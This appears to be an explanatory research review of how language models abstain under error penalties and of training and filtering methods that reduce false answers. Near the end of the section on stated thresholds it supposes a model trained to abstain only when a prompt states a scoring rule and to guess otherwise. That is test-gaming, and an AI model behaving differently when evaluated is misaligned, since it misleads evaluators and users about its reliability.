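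Half credit for partly correct answers rewards models for being less specific when they are unsure. Chen and colleagues give the example of naming the right genus of a plant or animal but not the species. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to its answer for the genus and 40% to its answer for the species, and that naming the wrong species counts as a contradiction, which loses 2 points. Ignoring small changes in the denominator, the expected score is 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.8 for naming the species and 0.5 × 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.375 for naming only the genus. SimpleQA would give no credit for the genus alone, even though it might be all the user needs.

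Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested, at 58.7%. They also used it to draft the questions and checklists, which human annotators then revised, so it may have had some advantage.

The penalty for contradictions also misses some false statements. For a question about dishes that use a certain ingredient, the checklist might name seven dishes and ask for at least two. A response that names a dish outside the checklist neither gains nor loses points for it, whether the dish is a real one that the checklist missed or an invention. A test of long answers therefore needs to check the precision of claims that its checklist doesn't cover.

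## Do models abstain more when told what an error costs?

Four frontier models abstained more when researchers stated a higher penalty for errors, though they still lost points by answering when the penalty was high. In most other tests, the size of the stated penalty made little difference. Whether the prompt offered abstention as a reply, and how it worded that offer, mattered much more.

### Four frontier models

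A test has an open rubric if the model is told how errors and abstentions are scored, and a closed rubric if it isn't. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues compared the two on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. For the open rubric, they added a line to each question instructing the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below a threshold t, and stating that an abstention would earn t points. The nonzero thresholds were 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to error penalties L of 1, 3 and 9. At t = 0, the line instructed the model never to abstain.

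The researchers also tried a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers the question twice and judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". When the stated rubric gives no points for abstaining, the model picks the better of the two answers instead. The table shows GPT-5's average score per question.

| Rubric and penalty | Without the method | With the method |
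|---|---|---|
| Closed, L = 0 (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Closed, L = 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Open, L = 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Open, L = 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

With a closed rubric, the method lowers GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to drop it. With a stated penalty of L = 1, the method raises its score from 0.18 to 0.30. The method also helps the other three models at every stated penalty, including zero.

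At L = 1, most of the benefit comes from deducting a point per error, whether or not the model is told about the deduction. With the closed rubric, which doesn't state the penalty, the method raises the score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty in the open rubric adds only another 0.02. The open rubric matters more at L = 0, where errors lose no points. There, the method can switch from abstaining to choosing the better answer, so it no longer lowers accuracy.

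Stating the rule changed the models' behavior even without the method. At L = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. With one exception, every increase in the threshold made the models abstain more.

But without the method, none of the four models abstained enough to avoid negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9. GPT-5 scored −0.31 at L = 3 and −1.34 at L = 9.

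At L = 9, GPT-5 scored −1.34, which is its share of right answers minus nine times its share of wrong ones. Since it gets only about half of the questions right when told to answer them all, its share of wrong answers must have been between about 15% and 20%, compared with 44% on the closed rubric. The stated penalty therefore seems to have prevented more than half of its errors. Even so, at most about 71% of the answers it still gave were right, while the rule required more than 90%.

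Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence. A model could also get such a score if it estimated its chances of being right fairly well but didn't compare them with the threshold. SimpleQA scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Offering abstention and pricing it

Moon argues that a model can follow a stated threshold only if abstaining is an available reply, the model has a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and it compares that estimate with the threshold. Reminding the model that it may abstain affects only the first condition, but it can raise the abstention rate a great deal.

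To separate the three, Moon gave Kalai and colleagues' rule to 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covering three stages of training in each of four model families. On 500 short factual questions, he compared the original wording with a version that added one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives abstention rates in percent, with two larger models for comparison.

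| Model and prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints, original wording | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Mean of 12 checkpoints, with the added line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B, original wording | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B, with the added line | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, original wording | 9 | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, with the added line | 57 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

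The added line raised the checkpoints' average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but this can't fully explain the lack of increase, because abstention didn't rise under the original wording either. In four other models, which abstained on 38 to 66% of questions with the added line, abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

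The models' decisions on individual questions are also hard to reconcile with a threshold. If the stated threshold doesn't change a model's belief about an answer, the model should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Under the original wording, the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one of them did it on 40%. Moon notes that a stated threshold could change a model's beliefs, but it's hard to see why a higher threshold would make a model surer of its answer.

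The added line mentions abstention as a possible reply and limits what else the model may write. Mentioning abstention seems to matter more. At t = 0.75, asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention. Two paraphrases of the 75% rule gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%, so rewording the same threshold had a larger effect than changing its value.

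Moon cites a related finding by Ling and colleagues that adding an "Unknown" option to true/false questions inflated abstention (*LLM abstention can be a prompt artifact, in addition to genuine uncertainty*, 2026). A test of claims that offers this option may therefore get more abstentions than one that doesn't, even from equally knowledgeable models.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5 Mini. They told the model the points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", and asked for its confidence. If the model abstained, it still had to give a best guess, which shows what it would have answered. The 14,267 questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects. The next table adds the threshold that each set of points implies, counting any payoff missing from the prompt as zero.

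| Points for right / wrong / "I don't know" | Implied threshold t | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / not mentioned | 0 | 87.8% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.2 | 0.2 | 76.7% |
| 1 / −1 / not mentioned | 0.5 | 84.8% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.6 | 0.6 | 73.5% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.8 | 0.8 | 73.7% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% |

GPT-5 Mini did not follow the threshold. If it had, its coverage would fall steadily down the table and be the same for prompts with the same threshold. But it answered more questions at a threshold of 0.5 with no announced reward for abstaining than at a threshold of 0.2 with a reward. With a one-point penalty for errors, announcing a reward of 0.2 for "I don't know" lowered coverage by 16 points, and raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered it by only 4 more. Moon similarly suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining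 matters more than how much.

Tests with extreme payoffs confirm that GPT-5 Mini wasn't maximising its points. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When they offered 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer, the best strategy was never to answer, but the model still answered 68% of the questions that it could get right.

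Other parts of the prompt had larger effects than most of the numbers. Adding five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, lowered coverage from 69% to 56%. Asking the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain lowered it from 97% to 29%. The same request made Llama 3 8B, an older model, decline nearly every question (0.2% coverage).

With the principles and a reward of 0.4, GPT-5 Mini declined to answer 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. It could therefore partly distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, even though the announced points had little influence on how often it abstained.

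Some large models respond to the specific threshold they are given, though imprecisely. Moon reports that *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) found that large models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose. But GPT-4o, a 2024 model, abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. That is probably too cautious, since it would be right only if GPT-4o had less than a 10% chance of answering correctly on nearly half of the questions.

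### Giving the model the probability

A model may not follow the threshold because it has no good estimate of its chance of being correct. To test this, Moon gave each of the 12 checkpoints its own earlier answer to a question, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. He used 50 questions and seven probabilities from 20% to 95%.

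For example, a model that follows the rule and states a probability of 70% gives the answer at t = 0.5 and withholds it at t = 0.9. If it states 20% or 95%, it makes the same choice at both thresholds. Moon's measure is the drop in the chance of answering as the threshold rises, in cases where the rule changes the choice, minus the drop in cases where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The checkpoints averaged 0.037.

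This result suggests that poor self-knowledge isn't the only problem. It doesn't fully isolate the models' ability to compare a probability with the threshold, because two of the four model families gave their own judgment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. The average also rose to 0.18 when Moon posed the choice without an actual question, and the checkpoints from one family, Tulu 3, reached 0.30 to 0.51. Small models seem to do the arithmetic less well when they are given a concrete question and answer.

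Two somewhat larger models did better when the prompt supplied a probability, at 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4. On questions without one, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points, even with the added line. They could apply a threshold to a number in the prompt but didn't apply it to their own uncertainty.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the same gap in larger models. Using their framework, RiskEval, they told models the penalty for a wrong answer (up to 100 points) and asked them to decide whether to answer and to give their confidence as a percentage. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Abstention rates and stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose. Adding an instruction to use that confidence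 when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers conclude that the models' confidence is informative but that the models don't act on it. This seems right for GPT-5 Mini. On Humanity's Last Exam, its average stated confidence was 67%, while answering at penalties of 10 or more requires at least 91%. Only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain at those penalties were consistent with its stated confidence.

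For other models, overconfidence explains more of the failure. With thinking on, Qwen3-Next stated an average confidence of 94%, so answering was often consistent with its stated confidence. That confidence was far too high, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.82. None of the ten models was well calibrated on these questions, and the lowest ECE was 0.47.

The ten include DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without thinking. Thinking made its stated confidence better calibrated, lowering its ECE from 0.74 to 0.47, but the share of its decisions to answer or abstain that matched that confidence fell from 18% to 12%.

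### Two reasoning models

Moon also ran a small exploratory test on two reasoning models from the OLMo 3 family. OLMo 3 Think abstained on 21% of 100 questions with no rule, 35% at t = 0.75 and 38% at t = 0.9. These figures count replies that ran out of space during reasoning as abstentions. Without those replies, the rates are 3%, 18% and 16%. Stating the rule made the model decline more questions, but raising t from 0.75 to 0.9 made little difference.

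The other model, RL-Zero General, abstained on 18%, 20% and 16% of 200 questions. Both models scored below zero at both thresholds. OLMo 3 Instruct, a version without long reasoning, abstained on about 70% of the same questions at both thresholds. That fits the earlier evidence that reasoning models tend to abstain less, although the training of these models also differs in other ways.

The test is too small to rule out a modest response to the stated cost of an error. For OLMo 3 Think, the change in abstention rate between the two thresholds could plausibly be anywhere from a 6-point fall to a 12-point rise. Grading is also uncertain for RL-Zero General, which doesn't mark where its reasoning ends. The main grader, a language model, counted 20% of its replies at t = 0.75 as abstentions, but a program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted only 1%.

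### Training the decision

If prompts aren't enough, training might teach a model to follow thresholds. Moon tried this on OLMo 3 7B Instruct with 2,276 trivia questions. He estimated the model's chance of being right on each question, then trained it to answer when that estimate was above the threshold stated in the prompt and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Some training prompts set a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, some told the model never to abstain, and some gave no rule.

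The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, which it had seen in training. At thresholds it hadn't seen, it answered 17% at 0.3, 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75. It should have answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. One reason may be that only 3.3% of the training questions called for an answer at 0.9, so the model may have learned little more than to abstain whenever it saw that threshold.

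Training on four thresholds, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, helped. The new version answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never answered a question at a strict threshold after declining it at a looser one. It also scored above always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it hadn't been trained on. It still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at a new threshold never matched the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring one it had been trained on. This version also had more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so the number of thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

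More seriously, both versions lost nearly all of their learned caution when asked to be brief. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at t = 0.75 jumped to about 93%.

Qwen2.5-7B did not show this failure. After the two-threshold training, it scored 0.088 at the unseen threshold of 0.75, up from −0.054 before the training. That result comes from a single training run and 500 questions.

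Moon also tried training OLMo 3 to state a better confidence, so that a program could compare it with the threshold. In two of three runs, the model learned to state 29% for almost every answer. This lowered its overconfidence but made the stated confidence useless for choosing among answers.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid the problem by having a program decide whether to show the model's answer. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and then judges whether its answer is correct. The program reads the probability that the model assigns to "true" in that judgment and corrects it using questions with known answers. It shows the answer only if the corrected probability is above the threshold.

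The table compares this with the prompt that named "I abstain", with results averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The last two columns show the gain over always abstaining, on the scale where a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t.

| Threshold t | Answered, prompt | Answered, program | Gain, prompt | Gain, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
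| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

By design, the program answers fewer questions as the threshold rises. Its gain is clear only at a threshold of 0.5, where it answers far more questions than the prompted models. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, he found no clear sign that the program chose better ones.

The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. After being fitted on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, the program gave too many wrong answers on PopQA, whose questions are more obscure. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. A developer whose users ask harder questions than the ones in the fitting set would have the same problem.

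Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence without correcting it. This raised all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5 Mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The gains show that the models' own decisions about whether to answer were poor, but they don't show that stated confidence was reliable enough to use at such high penalties.

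### Size, wording or grading?

Grading probably explains the least of the difference between the frontier models and the small ones. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' grading instructions, and his grader agreed with checked human labels on 97% of a random sample. His main result on thresholds stayed the same when he used the phrase-matching program as the grader. The choice of grader mattered more for his third requirement, which concerns whether the checkpoints declined more right answers than their self-assessments would have. That result also depended on how he handled answers that changed between prompts.

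Moon worded the rule the same way, so the wording can't explain the difference either. He also tested the rule on four of the small models with 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, to match the original experiment more closely. None of them abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. So the difference more likely comes from the models.

Size may explain why the four frontier models differ from Moon's. In three families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability. But two models with 32 billion parameters were as insensitive to the threshold as the small ones when deciding about their own answers. The frontier models were also trained differently from Moon's, and all four are reasoning models. Results from his two small reasoning models suggest that reasoning alone isn't enough to make a model respond to the threshold.

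The RiskEval results are harder to explain by model size, because the models tested include DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt's wording may matter. Wang and colleagues state a penalty, so a model has to work out that if an error loses 10 points, it should answer only when it is at least 91% confident. Kalai and colleagues state the confidence threshold directly. They report that a small check with error penalties gave similar scores, but the penalty wording they suggest also states the threshold.

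*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) supports this explanation. Moon reports that the frontier models refused more often as the stated penalty grew, and that they made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. The type of question may matter too, since a model might be more likely to answer after a long attempt at an exam problem than after failing to recall a name. Giving the same models the RiskEval questions with the threshold stated explicitly would show how much of the failure comes from wording.

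### Users rarely state a threshold

Users rarely tell a chatbot to "abstain if you are less than 75% sure", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are more realistic for this reason. A closed test could also measure whether the model can judge for itself how much harm an error would do, which an open test leaves out. Users shouldn't have to tell a model that a medical question calls for extra caution.

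Developers can state the threshold even if users don't. A company that builds a medical assistant, for example, could put it in the system prompt. An open rubric tests the right skill for that use, but the results so far suggest that stating the threshold isn't enough. The company would also need to check how often the model abstains at that threshold, using the exact wording it plans to use.

An open rubric can understate or overstate how careful a model is in ordinary use. A model that ignores a stated penalty might still be careful with a question about medicine, because ordinary language can affect it more than points do. GPT-5 Mini responded more strongly to a few sentences about honesty than to a penalty of 100 points. A developer could also train a model to abstain whenever a question states a scoring rule and to guess the rest of the time. That model would do well on every open rubric,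 but users who don't state a scoring rule would notice no difference.

GPT-5 already shows a milder form of this gap. Its net score was 0.18 with the rule and 0.05 without it, and most people use the model without it. A test that reports both scores would show how well a model follows a stated rule and how it behaves without one.

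## What happens when models are trained on scores that reward abstention?

Models trained with a penalty for errors learn to abstain. In tests on small and medium-sized models, this training sharply reduced wrong answers but usually lost some right ones too. On logic puzzles and mathematics, the trained models declined to answer many problems they would have got wrong. The results on factual questions are weaker, and in one recent study using a separate answer checker worked better than training the model itself.

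### How the reward enters training

In reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, the model writes several responses to each question and a grader scores them. In a common version, training then makes a response more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question: one right guess, three wrong guesses and four that say "I don't know". The table compares a reward for correctness alone with a three-way reward that has an error penalty of L = 1.

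| Response | Correctness reward | Difference from average | Three-way reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1 response) | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Wrong (3 responses) | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" (4 responses) | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.25 |

The correctness reward discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. The four guesses average +0.125 under this reward, so the model learns to guess more. Under the three-way reward, they average −0.25, so the model learns to abstain on questions like this one.

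*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares the two kinds of reward by training Qwen3-14B with each and testing both versions on short factual questions. The answers were scored at thresholds (t) of 0.6 and 0.8: an error lost t points, a right answer earned 1 − t, and an abstention earned 0. On TriviaQA, the version trained on correctness alone averaged −0.133 points per question, and the version trained with penalties averaged +0.034. On NQ-Open, the averages were −0.347 and −0.037. Training with penalties greatly improved both averages, but on NQ-Open the model would still have scored higher by never answering.

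A model can't learn from a reward for abstaining if it never abstains. When all eight responses are answers, raising t from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers every score by 0.3, so each score's difference from the average stays the same. This could be a problem for reasoning models, since ordinary reasoning training often makes them abstain less. They may need a prompt or some examples to get them to abstain before the reward has any effect.

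### How a large penalty leads to constant abstention

A penalty can also be too high for a weak model. Suppose a model gets 80% of easy puzzles right and 40% of hard ones. At L = 1, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on an easy puzzle and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on a hard one, so the model should abstain only on the hard ones. At L = 20, answering earns 0.8 − 20 × 0.2 = −3.2 points even on an easy puzzle, so the model should always abstain.

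With practice, the model might have reached 98% accuracy on easy puzzles, which would earn an average of 0.98 − 20 × 0.02 = 0.58 points per puzzle. But once all eight responses to every puzzle are "I don't know", every score is 0 and no score differs from the average. The model then has nothing to learn from and keeps abstaining.

### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, saw such a collapse at a penalty of 20. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the three-way reward with an adjustable penalty, and a badly formatted or unfinished response loses half of L. They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, on 80,000 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to work out from people's statements which of them always tell the truth and which always lie.

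With no penalty, the model got about 84% of the test puzzles right and almost never abstained. With a penalty of L = 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, and the other 3% were wrong or badly formatted. At L = 10, it abstained on roughly a third of the puzzles, and over 99% of the answers it gave were right. The models that did not collapse abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

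The model with L = 10 nearly collapsed too. It abstained on 97% of easy puzzles early in training, but on only 10% later. It probably recovered because it still answered a few puzzles and earned points for them.

The penalty for unfinished responses may have contributed to the collapse at L = 20. Before training, about a quarter of the model's responses to easy puzzles ran past the length limit. At L = 20, each of these would lose 10 points. Even if every finished response had been right, answering would have averaged 0.75 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.75 points, so a quick "I don't know" was the better choice.

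A later version of the paper adds competition mathematics problems, for which the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B. The table gives percentages of responses to 2,538 problems, with badly formatted responses counted as wrong.

| Training penalty L | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 93.4 |
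| 5 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 95.8 |

A penalty of 1 gives the best tradeoff. Compared with no penalty, it nearly halves the errors and lowers the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removes 19 percentage points of right answers and 2.5 of wrong ones, so about 88% of the answers given up were right. This fits a penalty of 10, under which a model should abstain when its confidence is below 91%. Scored with that penalty, the model trained on it gets about 35 points per 100 problems, and the model trained without a penalty gets about −26.

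The researchers report the same pattern on medical exam questions, which test factual knowledge more than the puzzles and mathematics problems do.

Abstentions on the puzzles also depended on how each attempt went. When the researchers asked the L = 1 model again after each abstention, up to 64 times in all, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstention fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so about four in five of the additional answers were right. A model can solve a puzzle on a new attempt after missing the solution on the last one, but asking it 64 times for an unfamiliar fact might only produce a guess.

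### One model for several penalties

Training a separate model for every penalty is impractical if users differ in how much an error harms them. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained one model on the mathematics problems, varying the penalty between 0 and 10 and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points over that range, compared with 34 points for the separate models. Another model, trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the varied penalties, did slightly better.

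The researchers suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise in the reward during training. They also note that a version of Wu and colleagues' method with the threshold in the prompt did not adapt to that threshold. Moon's training on four thresholds produced a stronger response, but requests for brevity undid it.

Abstention varies much more with the penalty when a program applies the threshold to the model's stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another model with RLCR, which rewards both correct answers and accurate statements of confidence, and withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. The abstention rate rose from 0% with no penalty to 55% at L = 10.

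At L = 1, this model did nearly as well as the one trained for that penalty. At L = 10, it got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, compared with 62.9% and 2.8% for the model trained for that penalty. The comparison somewhat disadvantages stated confidence, because one model had to handle every penalty and its percentages were not first corrected using separate questions. The thresholds for L = 2 and L = 5 gave almost identical results, so the model seems to have rarely stated a confidence between 67% and 83%.

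### Training the decision or checking the answer

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, from October 2026, compares training against filtering on factual questions. The researchers used Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off, so the results may not carry over to models that write a reasoning trace. They trained four variants with reinforcement learning on 504 TriviaQA questions, varying how many responses the training compared at once, whether each question appeared under one threshold or three, and whether the reward's penalty followed the stated threshold.

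The alternative filters answers without changing the model that produces them. The simpler filter works like Moon's program and has the original model judge its own answers. For the learned selector, the researchers trained a second copy of the model to judge them, using 8,000 answers already marked right or wrong.

The next table gives percentages of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, calculated from the published coverage and error rates and averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

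| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 | −0.141 |
| Training, penalty follows the threshold (best variant) | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 | +0.009 |
| Training, constant penalty | 31.9 | 14.4 | 53.7 | −0.027 |
| Simple filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 | +0.024 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 | +0.042 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the errors but also about half of the right answers. Even the best variant scored barely higher than always abstaining would. The learned selector let through far more right answers than the simple filter, with about the same number of wrong ones. Most of the extra answers came at the 0.85 threshold, where the simple filter let through only two of the 2,000 answers.

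The trained models hardly responded to the stated threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 points when the penalty followed the threshold and by 2.2 points when the penalty was constant. Results also varied so much between repeated runs that the researchers could not tell whether any of the training changes they tested helped.

The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the wrong approach, because the training was short and the selector learned from about four times as many questions. The grading may also have made the models too cautious. A response counted as right only if it exactly matched a listed answer, and the researchers found 40 right answers marked wrong among the 150 responses they checked. During training, the model would have lost points for such answers. The researchers deliberately oversampled some kinds of response, so the check doesn't give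 an overall error rate. Correcting the labels it covered barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

The selector did less well on NQ-Open, which it had not seen in training. It showed right answers to 5.4% of the questions and wrong answers to 4.1%. It did better than the simple filter (3.9% right and 6.8% wrong) but scored lower than always abstaining would have.

### TruthRL, MARGO and CALIBER

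TruthRL also trains the answering model with a three-way reward. Mohamadi and colleagues describe it as closest to their method with a penalty of 1. TruthRL uses a language model to judge whether answers are correct, which should avoid some of the errors of exact matching. But its data and training settings also differ from those of the October study, so we can't tell from its reported gains which change would have helped in that study.

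MARGO is a training method designed to stop reasoning from spoiling answers that a model would otherwise get right. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, found that turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B corrected 11.7% of its TriviaQA answers but changed another 7.5% from right to wrong. MARGO therefore compares six responses with reasoning and two without it in the same group during training.

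Suppose two of the six reasoned responses and both direct responses are right. A right response earns 1 point and any other loses 1. The average score of the reasoned responses alone is −0.33, so a wrong one is 0.67 below average. Including the direct responses raises the average to 0, so a wrong one is 1 below average. Training therefore discourages wrong reasoned responses more strongly when the model can answer correctly without reasoning.

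Over six sets of factual questions, average accuracy with reasoning rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data reached 23.3% and 27.9%. The choice of training questions mattered a great deal, since Qwen3-4B averaged only 22.9% when they were chosen at random.

MARGO's reward does not encourage abstention, because it deducts the same point for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer. The main results are accuracies, so it is unclear how much the training reduced false answers. On SimpleQA, for example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 5.0% to 5.8%, and the other 94% could be any mix of wrong answers and abstentions.

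CALIBER trains a model's stated confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, have the model state one confidence before its reasoning trace and another after its answer. If six of eight attempts at a problem are right, the target for the first number is 75% in every attempt. The target for the second is 100% in the six right attempts and 0% in the two wrong ones. Leaving out a point for correct formatting, the reward is

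correctness + [1 − (confidence before − success rate)²] + [1 − (confidence after − correctness)²]

The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics only, then tested them on both mathematics and factual questions. The table compares CALIBER with training on correctness alone, using the confidence the models stated after answering.

| Model and test | Accuracy, correctness alone | Accuracy, CALIBER | ECE, correctness alone | ECE, CALIBER |
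|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.9% | 78.0% | 0.211 | 0.028 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 64.5% | 63.0% | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 5.0% | 0.789 | 0.296 |
| 30B, mathematics | 83.3% | 81.7% | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.4% | 57.0% | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5.1% | 4.9% | 0.942 | 0.399 |

Training confidence on mathematics made it much better calibrated on facts, with little loss of accuracy. Simply training confidence accounts for most of this improvement. On TriviaQA, the best method that asks for confidence only once had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.121 for the smaller model and 0.119 for the larger. On SimpleQA with the larger model, one such method did slightly better than CALIBER.

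The reasoning itself changed the smaller model's confidence only a little. Outside mathematics, its stated confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. CALIBER doesn't reward abstention, so a developer would still need a program to withhold doubtful answers. On SimpleQA, that program would let through too many wrong answers unless the developer first corrected the stated confidence.

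### Do benchmarks have to change first?

None of these methods needed a new public benchmark, because developers can choose their own training rewards. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini at a time when most leaderboards counted only right answers. This is good evidence that developers can improve abstention before leaderboards change their scoring.

Defenders of reform, including Kalai and colleagues, reply that such models still rank lower in accuracy tables. The mathematics results from Reinforced Hesitation fit this argument. A developer choosing among the five versions by accuracy would pick the one trained without a penalty, even though the version with L = 1 makes only slightly more than half as many errors. Mohamadi and colleagues also call for benchmarks that penalize errors.

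Scoring reform matters most for uses where errors are serious and the model needs to be very cautious. GPT-5 Mini lost 2 points of accuracy and the L = 1 version lost about 1, which a developer might well accept for so many fewer errors. The L = 10 version lost 26 points. It would look much worse in an accuracy table, although it is the best of the five for someone who considers an error ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

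Developers can use a filter to get around the conflict. They can submit the unfiltered model to an accuracy leaderboard and give users the filtered one. But the leaderboard would then not show how often the filtered model is wrong or declines to answer.
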